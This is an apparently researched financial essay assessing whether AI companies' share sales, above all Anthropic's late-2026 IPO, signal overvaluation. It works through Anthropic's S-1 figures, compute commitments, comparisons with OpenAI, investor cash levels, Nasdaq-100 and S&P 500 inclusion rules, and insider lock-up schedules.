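Lamont's longest example is the railways of nineteenth-century Britain and America, where companies sold huge amounts of stock, built a great deal and then disappointed their shareholders. He gives no figures, but British railway shares peaked in 1845, within months of newspaper warnings about them, and lost more than half their value over the next five years. Thousands of miles of track opened anyway, and passengers, coal merchants and factory owners used it for generations.

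A useful railway can be a bad investment. Suppose a company spends $100 on a line between two towns and earns $12 a year from it. Attracted by the profit, a rival spends another $100 on a second line. The companies cut fares to win passengers, and each ends up earning $4 a year. If investors want a 10% annual return, each line is now worth about $40. Passengers have lower fares and a choice of trains, but the shareholders have lost about $120 of the $200 they invested.

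Everyone in this example could be acting sensibly. Lamont has called AI spending a "rational gamble" and compares it with laying track or drilling for oil. An oil company makes a sensible bet if it drills ten wells at $10 each, expecting one to bring in $150 and the other nine to be worthless. But someone who owns shares in only one well will probably lose everything.

Internet stocks took longer to disappoint investors. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, but prices didn't peak until March 2000, after the Nasdaq index had nearly quadrupled. Investors who bought the IPOs of 1997 gained 58% on average over three years. By October 2002, though, the Nasdaq was lower than on the day Greenspan spoke. He was right about where prices would end up, but an investor who acted on his warning would first have missed more than three years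 of gains.

Companies that listed after the dot-com crash made much of the profit from the internet. Lamont points to Netflix, which listed in 2002, and Google, which listed in 2004. Google was worth $28 billion at the end of its first day of trading and is now worth more than $4 trillion, so people who ignored every internet IPO of the 1990s could still have done extremely well by buying Google. The big winner from AI may likewise be a company that hasn't listed yet or doesn't exist yet.

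The pattern has more exceptions than Lamont suggests. Amazon listed in 1997 and Nvidia in January 1999, in the middle of the bubble, and Nvidia's market value has since grown from $600 million to over $4 trillion. Yahoo, which listed in 1996, rose 154% on its first day and then about 37-fold in the next three years. A few winners like these can make up for many failures, but only for investors who own them. Those investors may also need patience. Apple listed in 1980 and lagged the market for 22 years, according to Ritter.

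A railway can go bankrupt and be running trains again under new owners the next year, on track that lasts for decades. Much of the money in AI, by contrast, goes on short-lived chips, so a failed data centre would leave much less for its investors to recover and less cheap capacity for the next generation of companies.

### Whether companies sell shares because they need the money

One objection to Lamont's signal is that AI companies need so much money that they would sell shares at almost any reasonable price. Lamont accepts that they need the money and have "every legitimate non-valuation reason in the world" to raise it. But he replies that the internet companies of 1999 also had a wonderful technology to pay for, and most of their shareholders did badly.

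The objection is strong for Anthropic and OpenAI. A young company with little or no profit can't easily borrow $100 billion, so it has to sell shares whether they are cheap or expensive. Its decision to sell is therefore weak evidence of what its managers think the shares are worth.

Alphabet had more choice, because it makes large profits and can borrow easily. The sale was its first stock offering in over 20 years, according to Total Telecom. It had a use for the money, since it planned to invest $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026. But about $30 billion of the sale was to cover taxes on employees' share awards, according to Pulse 2.0's *Alphabet Raises $80 Billion To Expand AI Infrastructure And Compute Capacity*. That may have freed other cash for data centres, but a company that thought its shares were undervalued would probably have borrowed more instead.

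Alphabet's share sale also has innocent explanations. Long-term interest rates were around 5%, which made borrowing expensive, and the sale came to only about 2% of the company's value. One of the buyers was Berkshire Hathaway, which is known for refusing to overpay, so its purchase is some evidence that the shares weren't overpriced.

Lamont also looks at whether a company is borrowing. If it borrows to buy back shares, he takes it as a sign that its shares are cheap compared with its debt. If it sells both shares and bonds, he thinks investors may be overpaying for the whole company. SpaceX did both within about a month, following its IPO with a large bond sale. But a company with a lot to build would also sell both at a fair price, so the pattern alone doesn't show that investors are overpaying.

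A company that sells shares because it needs the money isn't taking advantage of the buyers, but they can still lose money if every rival raises and builds just as much. Both railway companies in the example needed their $100, and neither had to overcharge for its shares.

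## Whether Anthropic's revenue can support its price and its spending

Until Anthropic published its S-1 in late October 2026, people arguing about its price had to rely on leaks and the company's statements about its pace of sales. Anthropic amended the filing three times in November. The accounts support the optimists' view of its growth and show that its operations are close to breaking even. But Anthropic has also signed contracts for about $900 billion of computing power and infrastructure, more than 25 times its revenue over the previous 12 months.

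### Five quarters of accounts

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | – | – |
| October to December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | 48% | – |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | −$0.57 billion |

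Most of these figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which describes the first amendment. The rest come from subtracting known quarters from Anthropic's yearly and half-yearly totals.

The sharp slowdown to 47% returned Anthropic to about its growth rate at the end of 2025. The faster growth in the two quarters in between looks like a surge, which fits the suggestion that programming tools gave AI companies a one-off jump in sales. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the spring but only $5.4 billion in the summer. A shortage of computing power may have held it back, so the smaller increase is not clear evidence that demand was fading.

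Anthropic blamed its summer loss mainly on the $5.0 billion it spent on computing power under short-term deals, which cost much more than its long contracts, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, almost the same margin as in the spring. The computing expense is harder to excuse, because Anthropic will keep paying the higher rates if it keeps outgrowing its long contracts.

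The net loss is far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attributes the vast majority of it to convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Suppose a company borrows $10 and the lender may take one share instead of repayment. If the share rises from $10 to $30, the company books a $20 loss without paying out any cash. Such a loss hurts the other shareholders, because the lender gets a $30 share for $10, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic spent $80 billion more than it took in. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in those six months, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

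The most encouraging figure for shareholders is the cost of answering customers' requests. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts it at $2.4 billion for the first half, up 135% from a year earlier, while revenue rose 1,300%. That cost fell from about 88 cents per dollar of sales to 15 cents. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion, or about 60 cents per dollar of sales, on computing and infrastructure for research on future models. It could be extremely profitable for a while if it stopped developing new models, but its rivals would soon catch up. Its eventual profits therefore depend on whether it can let research spending grow more slowly than sales.

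### Customers and cloud partners

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces | 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 | 48% in the first half of 2026 |
| Revenue from the largest customers | 24% from two customers in 2025 | 21% from five customers in July to September 2026 |
| Customers paying $100,000 or more a year | 950 in September 2025 | over 11,900 in September 2026 |
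| Customers paying over $1 million a year | – | over 1,900 in September 2026 |
| Customers paying over $10 million a year | – | about 250 in September 2026 |

Anthropic depends less on its biggest customers than it did in 2025, but more on Amazon and Google. Those two companies handled the marketplace sales in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting on the draft filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives the 48% for 2026. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent it computing power, collect money from its customers and sell competing AI. They can also see its prices, and Anthropic warned investors that this might affect how they allocate computing power and which products they promote.

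If Anthropic lost Amazon as a marketplace, the companies that use Claude through it could presumably buy directly from Anthropic, so not all of those sales would be lost. But the switch would be slow and disruptive. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers were contracted to pay Anthropic another $10.8 billion, about two months of revenue at the summer's pace. Anthropic now offers discounts to companies that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

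Anthropic's customers have mostly increased their spending so far. Altimeter put net retention at over 500% in May, and by September it had reached about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. If that rate applies to all of Anthropic's revenue, those customers account for nearly three-quarters of sales. Companies that have increased their AI spending this much could also cut a lot of it in a bad year.

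### Sales that Anthropic counts in full and OpenAI doesn't

Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies as revenue and lists those companies' share as a sales and marketing cost. For sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI counts only the 20% it receives, according to the technology site The Decoder. On its other sales, OpenAI counts the full amount before paying Microsoft a 20% share.

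A $100 sale through Azure therefore adds $20 to OpenAI's revenue, while a $100 sale through Amazon adds $100 to Anthropic's, of which Anthropic keeps about $84. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the sale and has to deliver the product. Anthropic considers itself the seller and the cloud companies its distributors.

In April OpenAI claimed that counting the cloud partners' share of sales inflated Anthropic's annualised revenue by about $8 billion, and that the comparable figure was $22 billion instead of $30 billion (The Next Web's *OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors*). Judging by the accounts, $8 billion looks much too high. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid its partners about $351 million on $2.16 billion of cloud sales in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar. Those payments equalled less than 8% of its total revenue that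 year. For OpenAI's figure to be right, the partners would have had to keep more than half of what customers paid through them.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a similar estimate from a source familiar with Anthropic's finances, who said that excluding the partners' share would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. Anthropic's revenue would still have been about $20 billion a year ahead of OpenAI's at the summer's pace. Profit would be the same, because Anthropic subtracts the partners' share either way.

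### Why the price-to-sales multiples differ so much

Anthropic's revenue in its last four quarters was roughly $2 billion, $5 billion, $12 billion and $17 billion. The unrounded figures add up to $35.3 billion for the year, while multiplying the last quarter by four gives an annual rate of $67.8 billion. Anthropic's price is almost twice as high a multiple of the yearly total as it is of the annual rate.

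| Value of Anthropic | Revenue used | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $965 billion, May 2026 | $4.6 billion, calendar 2025 | 210 |
| $965 billion, May 2026 | $14 billion, annualised in February | 69 |
| $965 billion, May 2026 | $47 billion, annualised in May | 21 |
| $1.5 trillion, at the IPO | $35.3 billion, 12 months to September | 42 |
| $1.5 trillion, at the IPO | $67.8 billion, latest quarter times four | 22 |
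| $1.5 trillion, at the IPO | $137 billion, analysts' forecast for 2027 | 11 |

Reuters put a $1.5 trillion valuation at 40 times trailing sales, which implies revenue of about $37 billion, close to what the accounts show. Some commentary gave a multiple near 70, most likely because someone divided the May valuation by February's annualised revenue, though sales had more than tripled in between. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts annualised revenue at only $9 billion at the end of 2025, so even a figure a few months old could badly distort the result.

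For a company growing this quickly, the multiple of annualised revenue is more informative than the multiple of trailing revenue, and it barely changed between May and November. Buyers in the IPO paid about 55% more than the May investors for a business with about 44% more sales. The trailing multiple is still useful as a warning because it shows how much of the price depends on a level of sales that Anthropic has sustained for only a few months. Counting only the shares already issued would lower the November multiples by more than a quarter.

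In *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, Dean Baker (2026) objects to pricing a company on sales at all. He mocks a Financial Times calculator that ignores Anthropic's spending and multiplies its expected revenue by a number the reader picks. He is right that a dollar of sales is worth little if it costs a dollar to make. He also writes that Anthropic owes several hundred billion dollars a year for computing, and uses $300 billion in his example, but Anthropic's contracts require $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027.

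### Working backwards from the offer price

Under the assumptions used for the May price (a return of 10% a year without dividends, and shares at 25 times yearly profit), someone who bought at the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation needs Anthropic to be worth $2.42 trillion after five years and to make $97 billion a year in profit. If Anthropic keeps 25% of revenue as profit after tax, that would take $387 billion in yearly revenue.

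With tax at 21%, the 25% margin requires an operating margin of about 32%. Anthropic's best quarter so far had an operating margin of 8%, so the assumption is not pessimistic. The table changes one assumption at a time, and its last column shows how much revenue would have to grow from the current pace of $68 billion a year.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in five years | Revenue needed in ten years | Yearly growth over the first five years |
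|---|---|---|---|
| None | $387 billion | $622 billion | 42% |
| Investors want 15% a year | $483 billion | $971 billion | 48% |
| Profit margin of 15% | $644 billion | $1,037 billion | 57% |
| Profit margin of 35% | $276 billion | $445 billion | 32% |
| Shares trade at 18 times profit | $537 billion | $865 billion | 51% |
| Anthropic issues 3% more shares each year | $448 billion | $837 billion | 46% |
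| Buyer pays $110 a share, the price around 1 December | $512 billion | $825 billion | 50% |

Over five years, the profit margin matters most. To justify its price, Anthropic needs only slightly more revenue than Meta has now if its margin is 35%, but far more than Google has if its margin is 15%. Cheap open models and research costs can therefore ruin the investment by reducing the margin, even if sales grow as fast as expected.

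Growing 42% a year for five years would be very unusual for a company that already sells $68 billion a year, although Anthropic has just grown 47% in a quarter. If its revenue doubled in each of the first two years, it would need to grow only about 13% a year after that. But several of these assumptions could go wrong together. With a 15% margin and a multiple of 18, the revenue it would need in five years rises to almost $900 billion.

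### Bernstein and Cummings's case against a $2 trillion price

At the end of October, when people still expected a valuation of up to $2 trillion, Bernstein and Cummings did a similar calculation. They granted that Anthropic's growth was impressive and that it had made an operating profit in the spring, but concluded that the price still looked like a bubble. Assuming a 10% yearly return, a price of 21.3 times profit and an after-tax margin of 23.7%, they calculated that Anthropic would need $519 billion of revenue after five years, about $80 billion more than Google's current revenue.

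The $519 billion figure doesn't follow from the listed assumptions. Starting from $2 trillion, those assumptions give about $638 billion, which makes the case stronger than published. But Anthropic then listed at $1.5 trillion, and at that price the same assumptions require about $479 billion. The error and the lower price roughly cancel out, so the published figure is still reasonable for people who bought in the IPO. The assumptions also give Anthropic a 30% operating margin, higher than the 23.9% typical of large American technology companies. With the typical margin, the requirement at $1.5 trillion would be about $600 billion.

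Their comparison with Google is less convincing. They note that $519 billion is more than 14 times Google's revenue five years after its own listing, adjusted for inflation. That puts Google's figure at about $37 billion, and Anthropic's annual pace is already well above that. Because Anthropic was much bigger when it listed, it is more useful to compare how fast each company had to grow afterward.

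Bernstein and Cummings also stress Anthropic's spending commitments, which they put at $795 billion over ten years. These commitments don't enter their revenue calculation directly, but they make profit very sensitive to a shortfall in sales. Suppose Anthropic has to pay $117 billion for computing in some year and its other costs are 40% of revenue, slightly less than in the spring of 2026. With revenue of $250 billion, it makes a profit of $33 billion. If revenue is 20% lower, at $200 billion, profit falls by about 90%, to $3 billion. With revenue of $150 billion, it loses $27 billion.

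They expect any fall in the shares to come over several quarters, as investors see Anthropic miss its targets. If revenue reached only about half of what the $2 trillion valuation implied, they say, $1 trillion of wealth would disappear. That estimate is probably too low, because a company that misses by half would also tend to have a lower margin and a lower multiple.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay, and when

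Press reports in October put Anthropic's commitments at between $630 billion and $795 billion, apparently because they counted different groups of contracts. The amendment of 10 November puts the total at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the schedule. The table assumes that Anthropic's total for the years to 2030 includes the first 12 months.

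| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The bill for the first year is slightly more than Anthropic's current annualised revenue. If other costs stay at 40% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $118 billion of revenue that year to break even, which is less than the $137 billion analysts forecast for 2027. It would then need to average about $195 billion a year until the end of 2030, almost three times its current annualised revenue. Even that is well below the revenue needed to justify the offer price, so Anthropic could pay for everything it has ordered and still fall short of what its shareholders expected.

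Anthropic has committed to pay three cloud companies at least $276 billion: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. A week earlier the minimum was $269 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the capacity arrives. If a data centre opens a year late, the payments for it also start a year late.

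Anthropic has also arranged to postpone some payments. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes that cover rent on chips and add interest to the debt instead of requiring cash. At 9% interest, a $42 billion debt grows to about $65 billion in five years. Postponing payment makes sense if Anthropic's revenue will be much larger by then, but would hurt the company otherwise. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic might not receive this money when it needs it most.

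### Whether the commitments follow demand

Anthropic's defenders argue that it orders computing power because customers already want more than it can supply. The summer accounts support this. A company with idle capacity wouldn't have spent $5 billion on extra computing at high short-term prices. Each dollar of computing also brought in $2.08 of revenue in the spring, up from about 70 cents at the end of 2025. Long contracts are cheaper than short-term ones, so ordering too little in advance also costs money.

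Anthropic's long-term commitments have also grown more slowly than its sales. They had passed $417 billion by early 2026 and have slightly more than doubled since then, while quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters.

Demand in 2026 is weak evidence about demand in 2030, but Anthropic had to sign contracts now for computing capacity in 2030. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that if Anthropic orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not have the revenue to pay. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it considers possible. If Anthropic still follows that cautious rule, it would regard revenue of about $195 billion a year in the late 2020s as a poor result, unless it is counting on its cash to cover part of its spending. Amodei said this before Anthropic signed many of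 its current contracts, and outsiders can't check the percentiles.

Anthropic is more cautious in its S-1, where it warns investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments and that it expects growth to slow. Companies list every risk they can think of in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so readers can't infer from these warnings what managers privately expect. The first amendment to the S-1 contains a more unusual warning that Anthropic's models may soon speed up AI research enough to meet a threshold in the company's safety policy. Extra safety work could delay new models and the revenue from them, while Anthropic would still have to pay for computing.

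Anthropic may be able to cancel roughly a third of its spending commitments, though perhaps with penalties or long notice. Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion he counted was non-cancellable, and Bernstein and Cummings's figures give about 65%. One contract with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. SpaceX could therefore take back the computing power when Anthropic needs it. Later reporting put Anthropic's deal with SpaceX at up to $84.5 billion, and the exit terms for the larger deal may differ.

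Anthropic would run out of money in early 2030 if its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, its costs other than computing were $30 billion, and it paid every commitment on schedule. About 97% of the shares offered in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) were new, so most of the IPO money went to the company. With a private sale of $26 billion to business partners, it should have around $220 billion in cash. Under these assumptions, it would be short by about $33 billion in the first year and about $79 billion a year after that. If it could cancel 30% of each year's commitments, it would still have about $65 billion at the end of 2030.

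These numbers are crude, and a real slump would probably bring price cuts as well, but they suggest that Anthropic is in little danger of failing to pay its suppliers soon. Its shareholders are at much greater risk, because in both cases most of the money they invested would go on computing power that customers didn't want.

### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI hasn't published an S-1, so its figures come from documents that reached reporters. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, cites leaked audited accounts for 2025, verified by the Financial Times, that show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI also gave investors its results for the summer of 2026, which the Wall Street Journal reported and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) repeated.

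| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, including share awards | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.35 |
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Valuation divided by four times the quarter's revenue | 22 | 31 |

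OpenAI reported an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes the $2.6 billion cost of shares for staff. The table includes that cost because Anthropic's operating result also counts staff shares. How OpenAI counts Azure sales makes its revenue look smaller and its multiple higher, but it can't explain a gap of almost $13 billion in losses.

OpenAI's adjusted loss is shrinking relative to its revenue, from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the spring to $1.09 in the summer. Its sales to businesses also doubled in the quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes this as a rebound from slower growth. If revenue kept growing by half each quarter and the adjusted loss stayed at $10.9 billion, the loss would fall to about 32 cents per dollar of revenue after three more quarters. But the total loss has kept growing, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn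 a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Journal's assessment that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

OpenAI's computing plans are also larger than Anthropic's. The total of about $1.4 trillion that Gerstner pressed Altman on is about 35 times OpenAI's annualised revenue for the summer, while Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its own. The comparison is rough because nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that total is binding or when it is due.

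Investors have also had trouble determining OpenAI's sales. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the lower figure means OpenAI is priced at about 25 times its annualised revenue instead of about 18.

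## Whether investors have the money to buy so many new shares

On 27 May 2026, the day before Anthropic announced its $965 billion valuation, Anirban Sen of Reuters reported that large funds were getting ready to buy shares in SpaceX and OpenAI. They were starting to set aside cash and preparing to sell some of the shares they already owned.

Investors have put more money into IPOs in 2026 than Goldman Sachs expected. The bank had forecast that about 100 IPOs would raise $160 billion, according to Tickmill's *Institutional Insights*, a broker's summary of the bank's research. By about 20 November, 106 American IPOs had raised $223 billion. It is less clear how much more stock investors will buy, and at what price, as insiders become free to sell and OpenAI prepares its own listing.

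### How much cash the funds had

Sen's main evidence was a note that John Flood, a managing director at Goldman, sent to clients on 22 May. Flood wrote that American mutual funds had increased their cash before each of the four largest IPOs of the past few decades. But Sen did not name any fund that was doing the same in May 2026 or say how much cash any fund had added.

Flood said only that new members of a stock index could force index funds, which hold whatever is in the index, to sell some of their other shares. An index fund tries to stay fully invested, so it has little reason to save up cash beforehand. It usually buys a newcomer around the day it joins the index and pays by selling a little of everything else.

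Mutual funds' cash rose by a median of 3% in the month before four earlier IPOs (Visa, General Motors, Alibaba and Meta) and fell by 2% afterwards, according to Tickmill. In 2026 the funds held about $181 billion in cash, and 3% of that is about $5.4 billion. SpaceX raised at least $75 billion. If the funds behaved as they had in the past, their extra cash would have covered about 7% of the offering.

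The funds' $181 billion in cash was only 1.4% of their assets, close to the lowest share in 20 years. Tickmill takes this to mean that funds have room to build up cash. It also means that they can't buy much new stock without selling something, though the sales needn't be large. The funds have about $13 trillion in assets, so if they had bought half of a $75 billion offering entirely with money from selling other shares, they would have sold about $3 of every $1,000 they owned.

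Goldman looked for such selling around the four earlier IPOs and found no clear sign of it. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1% in the month before the listings and rose about 5% in the month after. Risky corporate bonds moved similarly, even though an IPO hardly competes with them for buyers, so general market conditions probably mattered more than the new shares.

This is mildly reassuring, but four cases are very few and a month is a short time. Visa listed in March 2008, half a year before the worst of the financial crisis. Each of the four raised the equivalent of about $100 billion in today's market, so neither SpaceX's offering nor Anthropic's was unusually large by that standard. But 2026 is unusual because both came within six months, along with Alphabet's sale of about $85 billion of shares.

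BNY, a bank that holds assets for large investors, found in June that its clients' cash was falling and expected the decline to continue. Cash was close to its ten-year average, and investors had been spending it on shares whenever prices dipped. This doesn't fit well with the idea that funds were saving up. However, BNY's figures cover many kinds of investors in several countries, and some American mutual funds may have been building up cash. BNY also warned that with less cash, investors could do less to support prices in a serious fall.

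Fund managers in Bank of America's November survey held little cash, so there was no sign of a large reserve for buying Anthropic shares then either. Some of them may have cut their technology holdings that month to buy Anthropic shares later, but the survey had no question about that, and their growing fear of an AI bubble explains the selling at least as well.

### How fast entry makes index funds buy

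Sen expected both the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500 to start admitting very large new companies sooner. Only the Nasdaq-100 did. It covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, and a newcomer used to need at least three full months of trading to join. Under rules that Nasdaq (2026) brought in on 1 May, a very large IPO can now join much earlier:

1. After the company's seventh day of trading, Nasdaq ranks it by its full value, including shares that don't trade on an exchange. It qualifies if it ranks among the index's 40 largest members.
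2. Nasdaq announces the addition after the tenth day.
3. The company normally joins after the fifteenth day. No other company has to leave, so the index can temporarily have more than 100 members.

The timetable changes near a quarterly review. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, so its seventh trading day was 30 November, the last day it could qualify for Nasdaq's annual December reshuffle. It will therefore join on 21 December with the other changes. If it had listed one day later, it would have had to wait at least five more trading days.

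Nasdaq limits the index weight of even large companies if they have a small free float, the part of their shares that outside investors can trade. It counts a company's listed shares only up to three times its free float. Nasdaq (2026) gives the example of a company worth $1 trillion with 6% of its shares trading. The free float is worth $60 billion, so Nasdaq counts $180 billion, which in March would have given the company a weight of about 1%. If funds with $600 billion track the index, they have to buy about $6 billion of the stock, or 10% of the shares that trade.

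Nasdaq's new index rules admit companies more easily but limit their weight more strictly. Before May, a company with less than 10% of its shares trading couldn't join, while one just above 10% counted at its full listed value. SpaceX sold less than 5% of its shares, so the old rule would have kept it out.

SpaceX joined the index under the new rules. By the normal timetable, it would have entered around 7 July. Funds tracking the index had to buy about $8.5 billion of its shares, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. The purchases didn't hold the price up for long, since SpaceX fell below its offer price on 15 July.

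Estimates of how much Anthropic stock the funds will have to buy differ widely. Bloomberg Intelligence expects about $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly $6 billion, including $4.5 billion from Invesco QQQ alone. JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion, according to Parekh.

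Nasdaq's example, in which funds buy $1 of stock for every $30 of value that the index counts, allows a rough check of these estimates. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in its IPO. Three times that number is worth about $409 billion at the 3 December closing price of $121, and one-thirtieth of that is $13.6 billion, close to JPMorgan's figure. Counting the free float only once gives $4.5 billion, which may explain the lowest estimate. The same method gives about $8.6 billion for SpaceX at its offer price.

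Even $13.6 billion is manageable, since it would buy about 112 million Anthropic shares and investors traded 857 million on the first day alone. Other traders also know the date, 21 December. If they buy shares beforehand to sell to the index funds, part of the effect on the price comes earlier, and the funds' customers pay a little more.

When Nasdaq consulted investors, some objected that fast entry would give the market less time to find a sensible price and might direct savers' money into unproven or overpriced shares (Nasdaq, 2026). Parekh compares the funds to force-fed geese. Nasdaq replies that such large companies are already well known and that heavy trading soon establishes a price.

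SpaceX's shares rose and fell sharply in their first five weeks, which supports the critics on the price. But the harm to an ordinary saver is limited. If a company makes up 1% of a fund and its shares fall by 30%, someone with $1,000 in the fund loses $3. The stronger objection is that the funds have to buy at any price, so they can't discourage a company from overpricing its shares when it lists.

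### Why the S&P 500 will take longer

On 4 June, eight days after Sen's report, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), the company that runs the S&P 500, decided not to give very large companies special treatment. Before joining the index, a newcomer must still trade for 12 months, have at least 10% of its shares available to investors, and make a net profit both in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. S&P had considered cutting the wait to six months and waiving the other two requirements for the largest companies.

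SpaceX therefore can't join before June 2027, and Anthropic can't join before November 2027. The profit test may delay SpaceX further. The investment firm Evercore ISI didn't expect SpaceX to make an annual profit until 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 won't count by November 2027, because S&P looks at only the latest four quarters. But Anthropic would still have to become profitable by then, which is uncertain because it spends heavily on computing.

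The risk for S&P is that funds tracking its index miss a large rise. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Eric Balchunas wondered whether the decision would prove wise but thought the index's brand was strong enough that it would hardly matter, according to Axios' *Surprise! S&P will not change its rules to get SpaceX in early* (2026). At the end of November, SpaceX was trading below its offer price, so S&P 500 funds had so far missed nothing by waiting.

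S&P did loosen the rules for its Total Market Index, which aims to include almost every investable American company. A company with less than 10% of its shares trading can now join if those shares are worth at least a tenth as much as the index's 100th largest company. If the 100th largest company is worth $150 billion, a newcomer needs $15 billion of tradable shares, a threshold SpaceX and Anthropic both passed easily. S&P can assess a newly listed company using its first day's closing price and add it after five business days' notice. Funds that track this index may therefore buy even sooner than Nasdaq-100 funds, but in proportion to the free float, without the tripling.

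Goldman calculated that a $1 trillion company with 10% of its shares trading would have a weight below 0.5% if it joined the S&P 500. To make room for it, index funds would sell less than 0.05% of the value of the other companies in the index. That is less than about $33 billion of shares, and less than 5% of average daily trading in those companies. Selling on that scale would barely move the price of Microsoft or Apple.

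The effect grows as insiders sell. If all of the company's shares trade, its weight and the number of its shares the funds have bought will both be about ten times as large. S&P's 12-month wait delays the first purchase until many insiders are free to sell, so the funds may then have to buy more at once. S&P can spread later increases over several dates, and most of the investors it consulted supported this.

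### When Anthropic's insiders can sell

Lock-ups often keep insiders from selling for 90 to 180 days. If they all end on one day, a huge number of shares can reach the market at once. Anthropic has staggered the end dates. The table uses prospectus figures reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and values the shares at the 3 December price of $121.

| Date | Shares that become sellable | Value at $121 | Running total | Part of all issued shares |
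|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, sold in the IPO | 1,127 million | $136 billion | 1.13 billion | 8% |
| 19 November, held by staff and non-founder directors | up to 315 million | $38 billion | 1.44 billion | 11% |
| 15 December | up to 303 million | $37 billion | 1.75 billion | 13% |
| 5 January | 303 million | $37 billion | 2.05 billion | 15% |
| 19 January | 353 million | $43 billion | 2.40 billion | 18% |
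| 2 February | 353 million | $43 billion | 2.75 billion | 21% |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | $206 billion | 4.45 billion | 33% |

More shares follow over the next year, roughly every two weeks after each set of results. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, more than the 13.4 billion now issued, because they include staff awards and convertible notes that haven't yet become shares.

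The 15 December release comes six days before Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100. At $121 a share, the newly sellable shares are worth almost three times the highest estimate of what index funds will have to buy. The funds could buy much of the stock sold that week if only a few holders sold, but not if most did.

Later releases also increase what index funds must buy. Nasdaq updates its float figures every quarter. By 2 February, the number of shares that could trade would exceed a third of the number of listed Class A shares, and Nasdaq's limit would stop applying. If Nasdaq then counted all 7.73 billion Class A shares in March, the funds would need about $31 billion of Anthropic stock at $121 a share, roughly $18 billion more than in December. The increase will probably be smaller because some of the released shares are unlisted Class N stock. According to Anthropic, business partners hold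 most of that class, and it generally converts to Class A only when they sell to outsiders. Nasdaq may also leave out shares that insiders are free to sell but show no sign of selling.

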